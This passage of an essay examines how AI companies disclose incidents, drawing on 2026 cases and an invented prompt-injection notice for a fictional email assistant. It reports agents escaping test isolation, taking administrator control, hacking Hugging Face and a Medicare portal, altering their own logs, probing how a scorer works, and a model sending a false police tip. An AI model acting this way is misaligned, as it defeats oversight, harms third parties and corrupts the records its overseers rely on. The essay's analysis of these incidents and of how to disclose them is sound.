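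OpenAI was more careful not to imply that the investigation was complete. It wrote that Irregular "has not identified impact beyond the affected site's own data" and that the audit was still going on. But the quoted phrase makes the harm to the website sound like a minor exception, when the model had broken into the site and used its credentials to operate it.

Meta said the cause lay outside the company. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, summarises Meta's account as a blunder by the evaluation partner. Anthropic also described a misunderstanding with Irregular, but said it was approaching the fixes as if it were responsible. For people outside these companies, blame matters less than whether other clients have the same problem, which they could not learn from any of the first three developers' announcements.

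### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced an intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The Record reports that the company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models it hosts. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data.

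Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. It published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). The table compares what OpenAI said in July with what these reports established.

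| What OpenAI said in July | What came out later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | The alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and staff had not acted fully on earlier warnings | True, but misleading |
| The tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" | Agents had been getting around the isolation since May | Contradicted |
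| The models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" | They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored | Partly contradicted |
| "No models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face" | The technical report agreed, but also described an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems by another unreleased model | True, with an important addition |

The first claim would lead most readers to think that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the attack. According to the technical report, however, an internal team saw agents in late May leaving each other messages in a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked the store offline, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it.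 They closed the routes they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and did not initially point to Hugging Face. OpenAI staff made the connection a day later, when they contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials they had found. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July response had not known about the message board. In its technical report, the company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

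The outside investigation was useful because it helped explain why the models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's first statement said that they broke in to steal test solutions. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues to how the scorer worked. Agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and altered them on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

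The two accounts call for different precautions. Developers can hide answers better if models are only trying to steal them, but if models are trying to fool whoever grades them, developers also have to consider whether they can trust the grades and logs. OpenAI's August post is close to METR's view, since it says that most of the agents had the right answer and kept going because they thought having it wasn't enough.

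Readers would have learned more about the damage to OpenAI itself from plain language. OpenAI wrote in its July statement that the models had performed "privilege escalation and lateral movement actions in our research testing environment". Few members of the public would understand from this that agents had made themselves administrators. In the first hours of 20 July, a day before the announcement, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents had been able to read 956 of the company's stored secrets.

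Press coverage also made part of the incident sound worse than OpenAI's account did. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services, and that they had only read two of the accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) described this as an attempt to breach four other companies. Entering one customer's account on a service is much less serious than breaking into the service itself.

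OpenAI reassured the public that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Without the starting rate, readers can't work out how much risk remains. A hundredfold drop from 50% would leave one run in 200, while the same drop from 1% would leave one in 10,000.

METR's investigation had limits that matter for judging OpenAI's statements. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying the period from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems and the company's response, so they couldn't check whether OpenAI had missed warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief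 independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's transport accident investigators get, by law if necessary.

The terms didn't prevent METR from contradicting OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them more. The investigation produced good evidence about why the agents acted as they did, but almost none about how well OpenAI responded.

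### Government websites and a false tip

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Australians learned of this 14 weeks later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Albanese considered the direct effects minor but said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach.

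OpenAI responded publicly that "our models took actions we did not intend". Nobody has contradicted this, but it is about the company's intentions. An Australian patient would first want to know whether anyone had seen their medical records, and the government, rather than OpenAI, answered that question.

In an earlier update, on 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had found "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials, and nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The Medicare breach, which involved a statistics portal, doesn't disprove either statement. But it had happened almost six weeks before the update, so anyone who took the update as a nearly complete list of incidents would have been wrong.

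On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and with census data, and said it had found no evidence of a compromise. Ortutay reports that the evaluator Transluce announced the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. OpenAI's statement remained true of the sites it had named, but Altman's description of the review as "extensive and ongoing" was a fairer guide to what might follow.

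A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police caused little damage but offended the people affected. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Viviani, 2026) describes how the model posed as someone with information about an unsolved murder and submitted the tip. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions on 9 October, and described the overall impact as minimal.

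Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They also pointed out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

"Minimal" is consistent with the later facts if it describes only the damage. But the damage was small because the police had filtered out the tip, not because Anthropic had stopped it. The company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests it took the fault more seriously than the word implies. Reporting the outcome and the behaviour separately would be clearer: "The police marked the tip as spam. Our model should never have sent it, and we took two months to detect and report it."

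### Announcements worth copying

OpenAI told the public about its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, and labelled the findings preliminary. It then added dated updates at the top of the same page, so returning readers could see what was new. But it left the original text below them unchanged, including the sentence about the models being "hyperfocused" on a solution. A note beside each superseded sentence would help readers who arrive through a search and skip the updates.

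Anthropic deserves credit for explaining its mistaken count. It gave the size of each search, the method and the reason the first search had missed a case. It had also published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August, before its full analysis was ready, to describe changes it had already made. This resembles the interim notice that American carmakers send before a repair exists.

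Investigators can also admit that they have not found a cause. METR wrote that it did not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. A company that can't explain a flaw in its model could say so too, and readers would then know that a complete fix may not come soon.

When a finding is hard for the public to judge, an independent panel can describe its limits. Suppose an AI company finds a new attack on some of the mathematics behind a common form of encryption. A panel of cryptographers might conclude that the attack does not break the encryption today but will probably improve, and advise organisations to keep using the encryption while they prepare a replacement.

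If the panel gave only its first conclusion, people might assume there was nothing to prepare for, and with only the second, some might abandon encryption that still protects them. A security manager who read both conclusions and the advice would know what to do now and that the advice may change.

METR wants independent investigations of AI incidents to become routine. It has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. A log kept as incidents occur would also make it harder for a company to lose track of a warning, as OpenAI did between May and July.

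### What companies risk by speaking

A detailed announcement gives others material to use against the company. In the week that OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, Axios reports. In November California sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. OpenAI's admission that early signals could have led to a faster response was useful to the public, but a defence lawyer would want to remove such an admission.

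Listed companies, such as Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, also have investors who may sell on bad news. A company may therefore hope that a rival will speak first and draw most of the attention. Speaking later also lets a company present its own case as the milder one. In its July post, Anthropic praised OpenAI for its openness and then listed four ways its own incidents differed, all favourable to Anthropic.

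A simple calculation shows when silence looks cheaper to a company. Suppose that announcing an incident costs it C in lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment. If it stays silent and someone exposes the incident, it pays C plus an extra penalty D for having hidden it. If the chance of exposure is q, silence has an expected cost of q(C + D), so announcing is cheaper only when

q > C / (C + D)

If the penalty for hiding equals the original cost, disclosure saves the company money only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. If the penalty is three times the original cost, the threshold falls to 25%. Reporting laws can raise the penalty, and outside researchers who look for traces of rogue agents raise the chance of exposure.

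One company's disclosure can also raise questions for its rivals. After Anthropic named Irregular, reporters could ask the other developers that used Irregular whether they had similar cases. OpenAI and Meta announced theirs within a week. Google did not, so this pressure does not always work before a newspaper contacts the company.

These incentives affect even independent investigators. METR acknowledges in a footnote that it needs good relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It says this influenced its judgement when drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Companies that never invite an investigator avoid that scrutiny. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major developers, so the companies with the most public incidents may simply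 be the ones that publish most.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union both require large AI developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to TensorFeed's summary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. The European deadlines in the table are from The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

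| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
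| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for the serious harms listed above |
| What users must receive | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

SB 53 provides for anonymised annual summaries of incident reports. Readers could learn from these that incidents are becoming more common, but not that their own assistant has a flaw. American carmakers, by contrast, have to write directly to the owners of defective cars.

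Many of the cases above would also be hard to fit into the legal categories. The false tip in Philadelphia injured nobody and breached no security. Even the Hugging Face attack is a doubtful case under SB 53, because lawyers could argue about each of the relevant conditions. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

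OpenAI has said that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. The Next Web objects that OpenAI signed the EU code, which contains deadlines. But it accepts OpenAI's point in this case, where agents had filled a dormant wiki with their posts, because the incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories. OpenAI promised its own disclosure framework within weeks. It has also asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls.

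Legal deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of an incident. The Next Web points out that becoming aware can take a lot of work, since Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to be reasonably sure of its count. A company that searches less will discover fewer incidents and face fewer deadlines. It can also be unclear when a company became aware. One OpenAI team had seen the agents' message board in May, but the leaders responsible for incidents learned of it in July. A law that counts only from the second date gives companies with poor internal communication more time to report.

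A reporting deadline might not have made Google's case public any sooner. If Google heard from Irregular in late July and the incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report would have been due to officials in early August, but the public might still have learned of the incident only from *The Wall Street Journal*.

### Whether early facts are too unreliable to publish

Companies that delay can argue that early facts are often wrong, and that correcting them in public causes confusion and reduces trust. The 2026 cases partly support this. Anthropic missed a fourth incident because it relied on a quick automated search, which it says it chose partly to disclose sooner. METR's investigation did not support OpenAI's first account of the motive. Companies also have to tell the affected organisations first, and publishing technical details before a flaw is fixed can put others at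 risk. OpenAI named the faulty software a week after its first statement, once it had reported the flaw to the software's maker.

These reasons justify days of delay more easily than months. Anthropic took three days from finding its incidents to telling the organisations it could reach, and another three to tell the public. OpenAI took six days to publish what Irregular had told it. Google took about seven weeks to disclose incidents with the same vendor and cause. The complexity of the facts is unlikely to be the main reason, though Google may have had others that it has not made public.

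Unreliable facts can't explain delays in detection. In Philadelphia, much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed anything. The fourth Irregular case went unnoticed for about seven months. Better monitoring would have helped there far more than faster announcements.

The early errors were in explanations of why the models had acted, descriptions of how good the safeguards were, and suggestions that the search was complete. Such statements are also the ones that reassure people most. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July did not identify the attacker, but it remained useful because it told people what the company knew about the damage and what it was still checking. The basic facts in the later announcements also held up, including which systems the models had entered, roughly when, and whom the company had told. A company worried about publishing too early could leave the reassuring statements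 out of its first announcement and still warn everyone who needs to act.

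## Writing and testing a notice for a flaw that remains

A company that leaves unsupported reassurance out of a notice still has to include useful information. The following example is invented, including every name, date and figure.

An assistant called Pigeon reads its users' email and can send messages for them, but has no other access to the internet. Hidden instructions in an incoming email can make Pigeon forward private messages to a stranger. The developer's testers wrote 1,000 attack emails and tried each one once on the old model and once on a retrained model. The attacks worked 120 times on the old model (12%) and ten times on the retrained model (1%). The testers then sent a series of attack emails to each of 100 accounts on the retrained model. At least one attack had worked on nine of the accounts after ten emails each, and on 15 accounts after 20 emails each.

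The developer put the new model into its own app on 9 November 2026. It searched its logs from 1 October to 8 November and found no attacks, but the search caught only 12 of the 20 examples staff had planted.

### A notice that reassures too much

> We recently resolved a rare issue that could cause Pigeon to act on unintended instructions. Pigeon is now 92% safer and blocks 99% of attacks. We have no evidence of misuse. You don't need to do anything.

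| Phrase | What readers may conclude | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| "recently resolved" | The flaw has gone | Some attacks still work, and "recently" gives no date |
| "rare issue" | Few users have it | Everyone who lets Pigeon send email has it, and nobody knows how common attacks are |
| "act on unintended instructions" | Pigeon may misunderstand a request | Pigeon may forward private email to a stranger |
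| "92% safer" | Nearly all the danger has gone | The success rate per attempt fell from 12% to 1% in one set of tests |
| "blocks 99% of attacks" | An attacker has almost no chance | An attacker with 20 tries got into 15 of 100 accounts |
| "no evidence of misuse" | The developer would have noticed any | The log search missed 8 of 20 planted attacks |
| "You don't need to do anything" | Users can't reduce the danger | Users can stop the forwarding by switching off one setting |

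The 92% figure is correct, since a drop from 12% to 1% is a reduction of about 92%. But according to the FDA guide, people think a reduction is larger when they read it as a relative change than when they see the two rates, and this is as true of medical students as of the public.

The word "rare" may not reassure people. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of research on medicine leaflets, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" put its probability at 18.0% on average, while those who read the equivalent number put it at 2.1%. A meta-analysis, *Words or numbers?*, found the same kind of overestimate, and found that words affected people's decisions about taking a drug more than numbers did. These studies compared "rare" with a number, not with saying nothing about frequency, so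 they don't contradict the EU's ban on the phrase "in rare situations", but they give a developer another reason to use a figure.

### A better notice

> **Hidden text in an email can make Pigeon send your messages to a stranger**
>
> 9 November 2026
>
> Switch off "Send email for me" in Settings unless you need it. Pigeon then can't send anything, but it can still read and summarise your email.
>
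> **What can happen:** An attacker can hide instructions in an email. If Pigeon follows them, it can forward your private messages without asking you.
>
> **Who this affects:** This affects you if Pigeon can read your email and "Send email for me" is on.
>
> **What we changed:** On 9 November we updated Pigeon in our app. Out of every 100 attack emails in our tests, 12 worked before the update and 1 works now.
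>
> **What remains:** The update does not remove the flaw. An attacker who sends several emails has a better chance than 1 in 100.
>
> **What we don't know:** We don't know how many people receive these emails, or how well a more skilled attacker would do. We found no attacks in our logs from 1 October to 8 November, but our search caught only 12 of 20 test attacks.
>
> **What else to do now:** Look in your Sent folder for messages you did not write. If you find one, tell us, and warn the people whose messages it contained.
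>
> **Next update:** By 9 December, or sooner if we find a real attack.

The harm and the main action come first because many people read only the first sentence of a warning. The FDA guide describes a model of how much solvent people would inhale if they read and followed only the first five items on a paint stripper's label. The label on one of the six products in the model gave these readers much more useful information than the others did.

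The notice also explains what switching off the setting achieves. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* cites a review of warnings that arouse fear. In that review, showing people that an action works and that they can carry it out mattered more than frightening them.

"Who this affects" refers to a setting that readers can check, because many people who knew about the Equifax breach never found out whether it had affected them. The test figures use the same denominator and give both successes and failures, as the FDA guide recommends, because people with weaker number skills are easily swayed when they see only one. The vaccine experiments support admitting doubt at the start, and the research on COVID statistics supports giving numbers rather than a vague "this may change".

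Other choices are matters of judgement. For example, no experiment has measured whether promising a date for the next update helps. American carmakers' interim letters are a precedent for writing twice, but they don't show how long to wait between messages. A month gives the developer time to learn something, and readers may still remember the first message.

The length of the notice is also debatable. The FDA guide describes research on hospital quality reports in which people understood more and chose better when they received less information. But *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) tested emergency alerts about five hazards, including blackouts and chemical releases, and found an advantage for complete messages in a standard format. People who read them understood and believed them more, and felt more able to act, than people who read the usual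 kind of alert, even a complete one. A fixed list of parts with a sentence or two in each is a reasonable compromise, as long as the developer puts everything else on a linked page.

### Shorter and longer versions

The product screen has room for one line and two buttons, "Turn off sending" and "Details":

> Hidden text in an email can still make Pigeon forward your mail to a stranger.

A shortened notice must still include the harm, the fact that the flaw remains and something readers can do about it. The test figures can go, because "1 in 100" without the test conditions is worse than no figure. An editor short of space might write "We've improved Pigeon's email protection", which mentions the fix but omits the remaining flaw.

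Short emergency messages often leave out important content. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5% of American alerts sent to phones contained all five recommended kinds of content. Figures from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, put the share at 2.9% for alerts of up to 90 characters and 21.1% for those of up to 360. More space helped, but most of the longer alerts were still incomplete, so writers also need a checklist.

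The "Details" button matters because people tend to look for confirmation before they protect themselves. *Milling and Public Warnings*, by Wood, Mileti and colleagues, argues that alerts should reduce this habit. The button should open the dated notice on the developer's own website.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a short label, "Elevated Risk", for features whose dangers, chiefly prompt injection, the industry has not yet fully addressed. The label appears where people decide whether to use such a feature, for example on the screen where a programmer gives a coding agent internet access. It describes neither the harm nor a precaution, so users must rely on the explanation beside it.

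Businesses that build on Pigeon need more detail:

| Part | Version for businesses |
|---|---|
| What can happen | If your product lets Pigeon read outside email and send messages, an attacker can use it to obtain your customers' mail. |
| Versions | The flaw affects versions 3.0 to 3.2. Only 3.2, released on 9 November 2026, has the update. |
| Test results | We tried 1,000 attack emails once each. On 3.1, 120 worked; on 3.2, ten did (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 1.8%). With repeated tries on 3.2, at least one email worked on 9 of 100 accounts within ten emails and on 15 within 20. |
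| Limits of the tests | We wrote the attacks against 3.1, in English and without attachments. We have not tested attackers who adapt to 3.2. |
| What to do | Move to 3.2. Remove permission to send wherever you don't need it, and enforce this in your own software. |
| Your users | Send them the public notice within ten days. |
| Next update | By 9 December, or sooner if we find a real attack. |

The ten days come from the American rule for car leasing companies. None of the versions contains a working attack.

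### What readers already believe

According to Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, a message should focus on what people need to know and don't know already. Their method compares specialists' understanding of how a harm arises with the public's. A mental model is someone's working picture of how a thing happens. Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* divides the method into five steps, which the developer of Pigeon could apply like this:

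1. Ask users what they want from Pigeon and what choices they face, then gather the specialist knowledge that bears on those choices.
2. Draw a diagram of how the harm arises. An attacker sends an email, Pigeon reads it and obeys, Pigeon has permission to send, and private messages leave the account. Arrows connect each factor to the ones it affects.
3. Interview users, starting with an open question such as "What happens when Pigeon reads an email?" and following up in their own words.
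4. Compare their answers with the diagram, and correct the diagram if users raise something the specialists missed.
5. Write sentences that fill the gaps, then test them.

The FDA guide suggests 20 or 30 interviews if people's beliefs are fairly similar. If one user in ten holds a belief, 30 interviews with randomly chosen users would have about a 4% chance of missing it. The interviews would give only a rough idea of how common the belief is.

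Such interviews have surprised specialists. People in one study thought that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, would contaminate a home for a long time, but the problem is easy to fix. In Kenya, food safety experts didn't know that consumers avoided disinfected chicken because they feared the chemicals.

Interviews about Pigeon might produce these results, which are also invented:

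| Specialists' account | What some users believe | Sentence to add |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeon only has to read the email | "I'm safe if I don't click on links" | "This can happen even if you don't click on anything." |
| An attacker can make the text invisible | "I'd notice a strange email" | "You may not be able to see the instructions." |
| Pigeon uses the permission it already has | "A new password would stop it" | "Changing your password does not help." |

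The specialists might also learn why some users leave sending on. If those users think that switching it off deletes their drafts, one sentence in the notice could correct the mistake.

### Testing whether readers understand the notice

The cheapest test is to ask a few people from the intended audience to read the draft and say whatever comes to mind. This can reveal interpretations the writer didn't expect. The FDA guide describes a disclaimer on dietary supplements stating that the agency had not approved them. Some readers thought this meant the product was so effective that the agency allowed its side effects.

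The next step is to ask readers comprehension questions. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) says the agency sometimes requires companies to run comprehension studies on proposed labels for nonprescription medicines. In the EU, medicine makers must test their leaflets on people. *Making leaflets clearer* quotes the official standard, under which 90% of participants must find a piece of information and 90% of those must show that they understand it. This means about 16 out of 20 people must do both.

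That is a lenient test. If only 70% of the public could find and understand the information, a random sample of 20 people would still have 16 or more successes about one time in four. A company with millions of users can afford a larger sample.

Good questions make readers apply the notice instead of repeating it:

- You never click on links in emails. Could this still happen to you? (Yes)
- You have switched off "Send email for me". Can Pigeon still forward your messages? (No)
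- Do you have to stop using Pigeon to summarise email? (No)
- Has the update removed the flaw? (No)

The third question tests whether the notice causes needless alarm. Most people would probably answer it correctly without reading the notice, but the FDA guide recommends including such questions because a notice can also create misunderstandings.

### Comparing readers' estimates with the developer's figure

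People can answer all of these questions correctly and still misjudge the size of the risk, so the developer also asks for a number: "An attacker sends ten of these emails to each of 100 people who use Pigeon. For how many people will at least one email work?" The developer's own test gave nine. The developer can't fairly ask readers how many users will be attacked in a year, because it has no figure for that itself.

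Suppose 40 people read the notice with the three sentences added after the interviews, and another 40 read a revised version. An estimate between half and double the developer's figure, or 5 to 18, counts as close enough. This range is a judgement, since no accepted standard exists.

| Result | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Answered every comprehension question correctly | 37 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
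| Middle estimate (developer's figure: 9) | 2 | 10 |
| Estimated below 5 | 31 | 6 |
| Estimated 5 to 18 | 6 | 29 |
| Estimated above 18 | 3 | 5 |

The first version passes on comprehension, at 93%, but fails on calibration, because 31 of 40 readers put the risk at less than about half of what the developer measured. They understand "1 in 100" but apply it to the whole series of emails. The notice is therefore falsely reassuring, even though it warns that several emails give an attacker a better chance.

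Readers are likely to make this mistake. The FDA guide cites research showing that people underestimate how quickly risk grows with repeated exposure, and it suggests doing the calculation for them. The revised version therefore replaces the warning about several emails with a result: "When we sent 20 attack emails to each of 100 accounts, at least one worked on 15 accounts." Asking readers about ten emails instead of 20 stops them from copying the answer.

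The middle estimate isn't enough by itself. If half the readers guessed 0 and half guessed 18, the middle estimate would be exactly right, but half the readers would still feel safe.

The final test is whether people act on the notice. The developer can show two versions of it to randomly chosen groups of users and count how many switch off sending and how many stop using Pigeon. It can continue this test after release, when every user has at least one of the versions.

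A developer with an urgent flaw may have only a day to write and test a notice, and showing a draft to outsiders could leak the flaw. It can prepare by testing a template notice about an invented product well in advance. The FDA guide similarly advises testing crisis messages ahead of time to find terms that mislead or offend people.

### Updates and corrections

Every claim needs a fixed date. OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* carried the line "Updated: 5 days ago", which is no use to someone reading a saved copy a month later. OpenAI's announcement of the labels is better, with a date of 13 February 2026 and an update dated 4 June above the original text. According to the update, Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits ChatGPT's connections to the web and other services, is reaching personal accounts. But the original sentence saying consumers would get it "in the coming months" remains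 below, with no note beside it.

A notice should also state what finding would change it. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use", a condition that outsiders can't check. Pigeon's developer could write: "We will withdraw this warning when an outside tester sends 20 new attack emails to each of 3,000 accounts and none works." By the rule of three, that result would put the success rate per account below about 0.1%, at least for the kind of attack tested. The developer should also commit to acting on bad news, for example by writing to every user within two days of finding a real attack.

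A correction should reach the same people through the same channel as the original claim. If the error appeared on the product screen, correcting it only on a web page would leave most readers misinformed. For example:

> **Correction, 20 November 2026:** On 9 November we told you that 1 in 100 attack emails worked. In a stronger test, 6 in 100 did. We still advise you to switch off "Send email for me" unless you need it.

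The old notice should stay online, with the date of the change beside the sentence that was wrong. Readers can then see what the company knew at the time, and a business can check whether it relied on the old figure. No experiment has compared prominent corrections with less visible ones, so the reason for this rule is fairness to the people who believed the first message.

The Northwest Center for Public Health Practice's *Don't Over Reassure* advises officials to err on the side of caution, because the public accepts a revision more easily when the news gets better. A developer could misuse this advice by publishing an inflated figure so that every later notice brings good news. It is better to publish the measured rate with the upper end of its range.

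### Objections

Many users won't read the notice, and the FDA guide calls risk communication a weak way to change behaviour when used alone. The developer should therefore also switch off sending for everyone who has never used it. Users who want the feature still need the notice, as do the businesses and journalists who will explain the flaw to others.

People also heed warnings less as they see more of them. Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured this over three weeks with 102 people who downloaded phone apps every weekday and saw nearly five permission warnings a day. About a third of the warnings concerned risky permissions. One group always saw the same warning, while the other saw its appearance change. At first, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the group that saw the same warning rejected 55%, and the other group rejected 76%. People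 became more careful again after a day or more without warnings.

Part of the decline may have had another cause. Nothing bad happened to people who installed a risky app, so they may have concluded that the warnings were empty. Most Pigeon users would have the same experience, since attacks are probably uncommon.

A permanent banner is therefore a poor choice. The developer should show the line when someone connects an email account or switches on sending, and again when the facts change. It can vary the colours and layout but keep the words and their order the same. This would combine the findings of Vance et al. with those of Sutton and colleagues, though nobody has tested the combination.

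Lawyers may object that a plain statement of the flaw will be used in a lawsuit. They may prefer what the FDA guide calls the "just say it" approach, in which a company meets a legal duty by making information available, whether or not anyone understands it. A note of this kind on OpenAI's help page excludes labelled features from the company's standard warranties. Such a note does little harm if it appears below a clear explanation, but it can't replace the explanation.

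The lawyers' concern is reasonable when it comes to fault, because users can wait for an investigation to learn who should have found the flaw sooner. The first notice should still tell them about the harm, the remaining risk and what action to take. Lawyers can check each of these statements against the developer's records, so the statements should be easier to defend than "resolved" or "92% safer".

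If lawyers change the wording, for example from "can send your messages to a stranger" to "may result in unintended disclosure of content", the developer should test the notice again.
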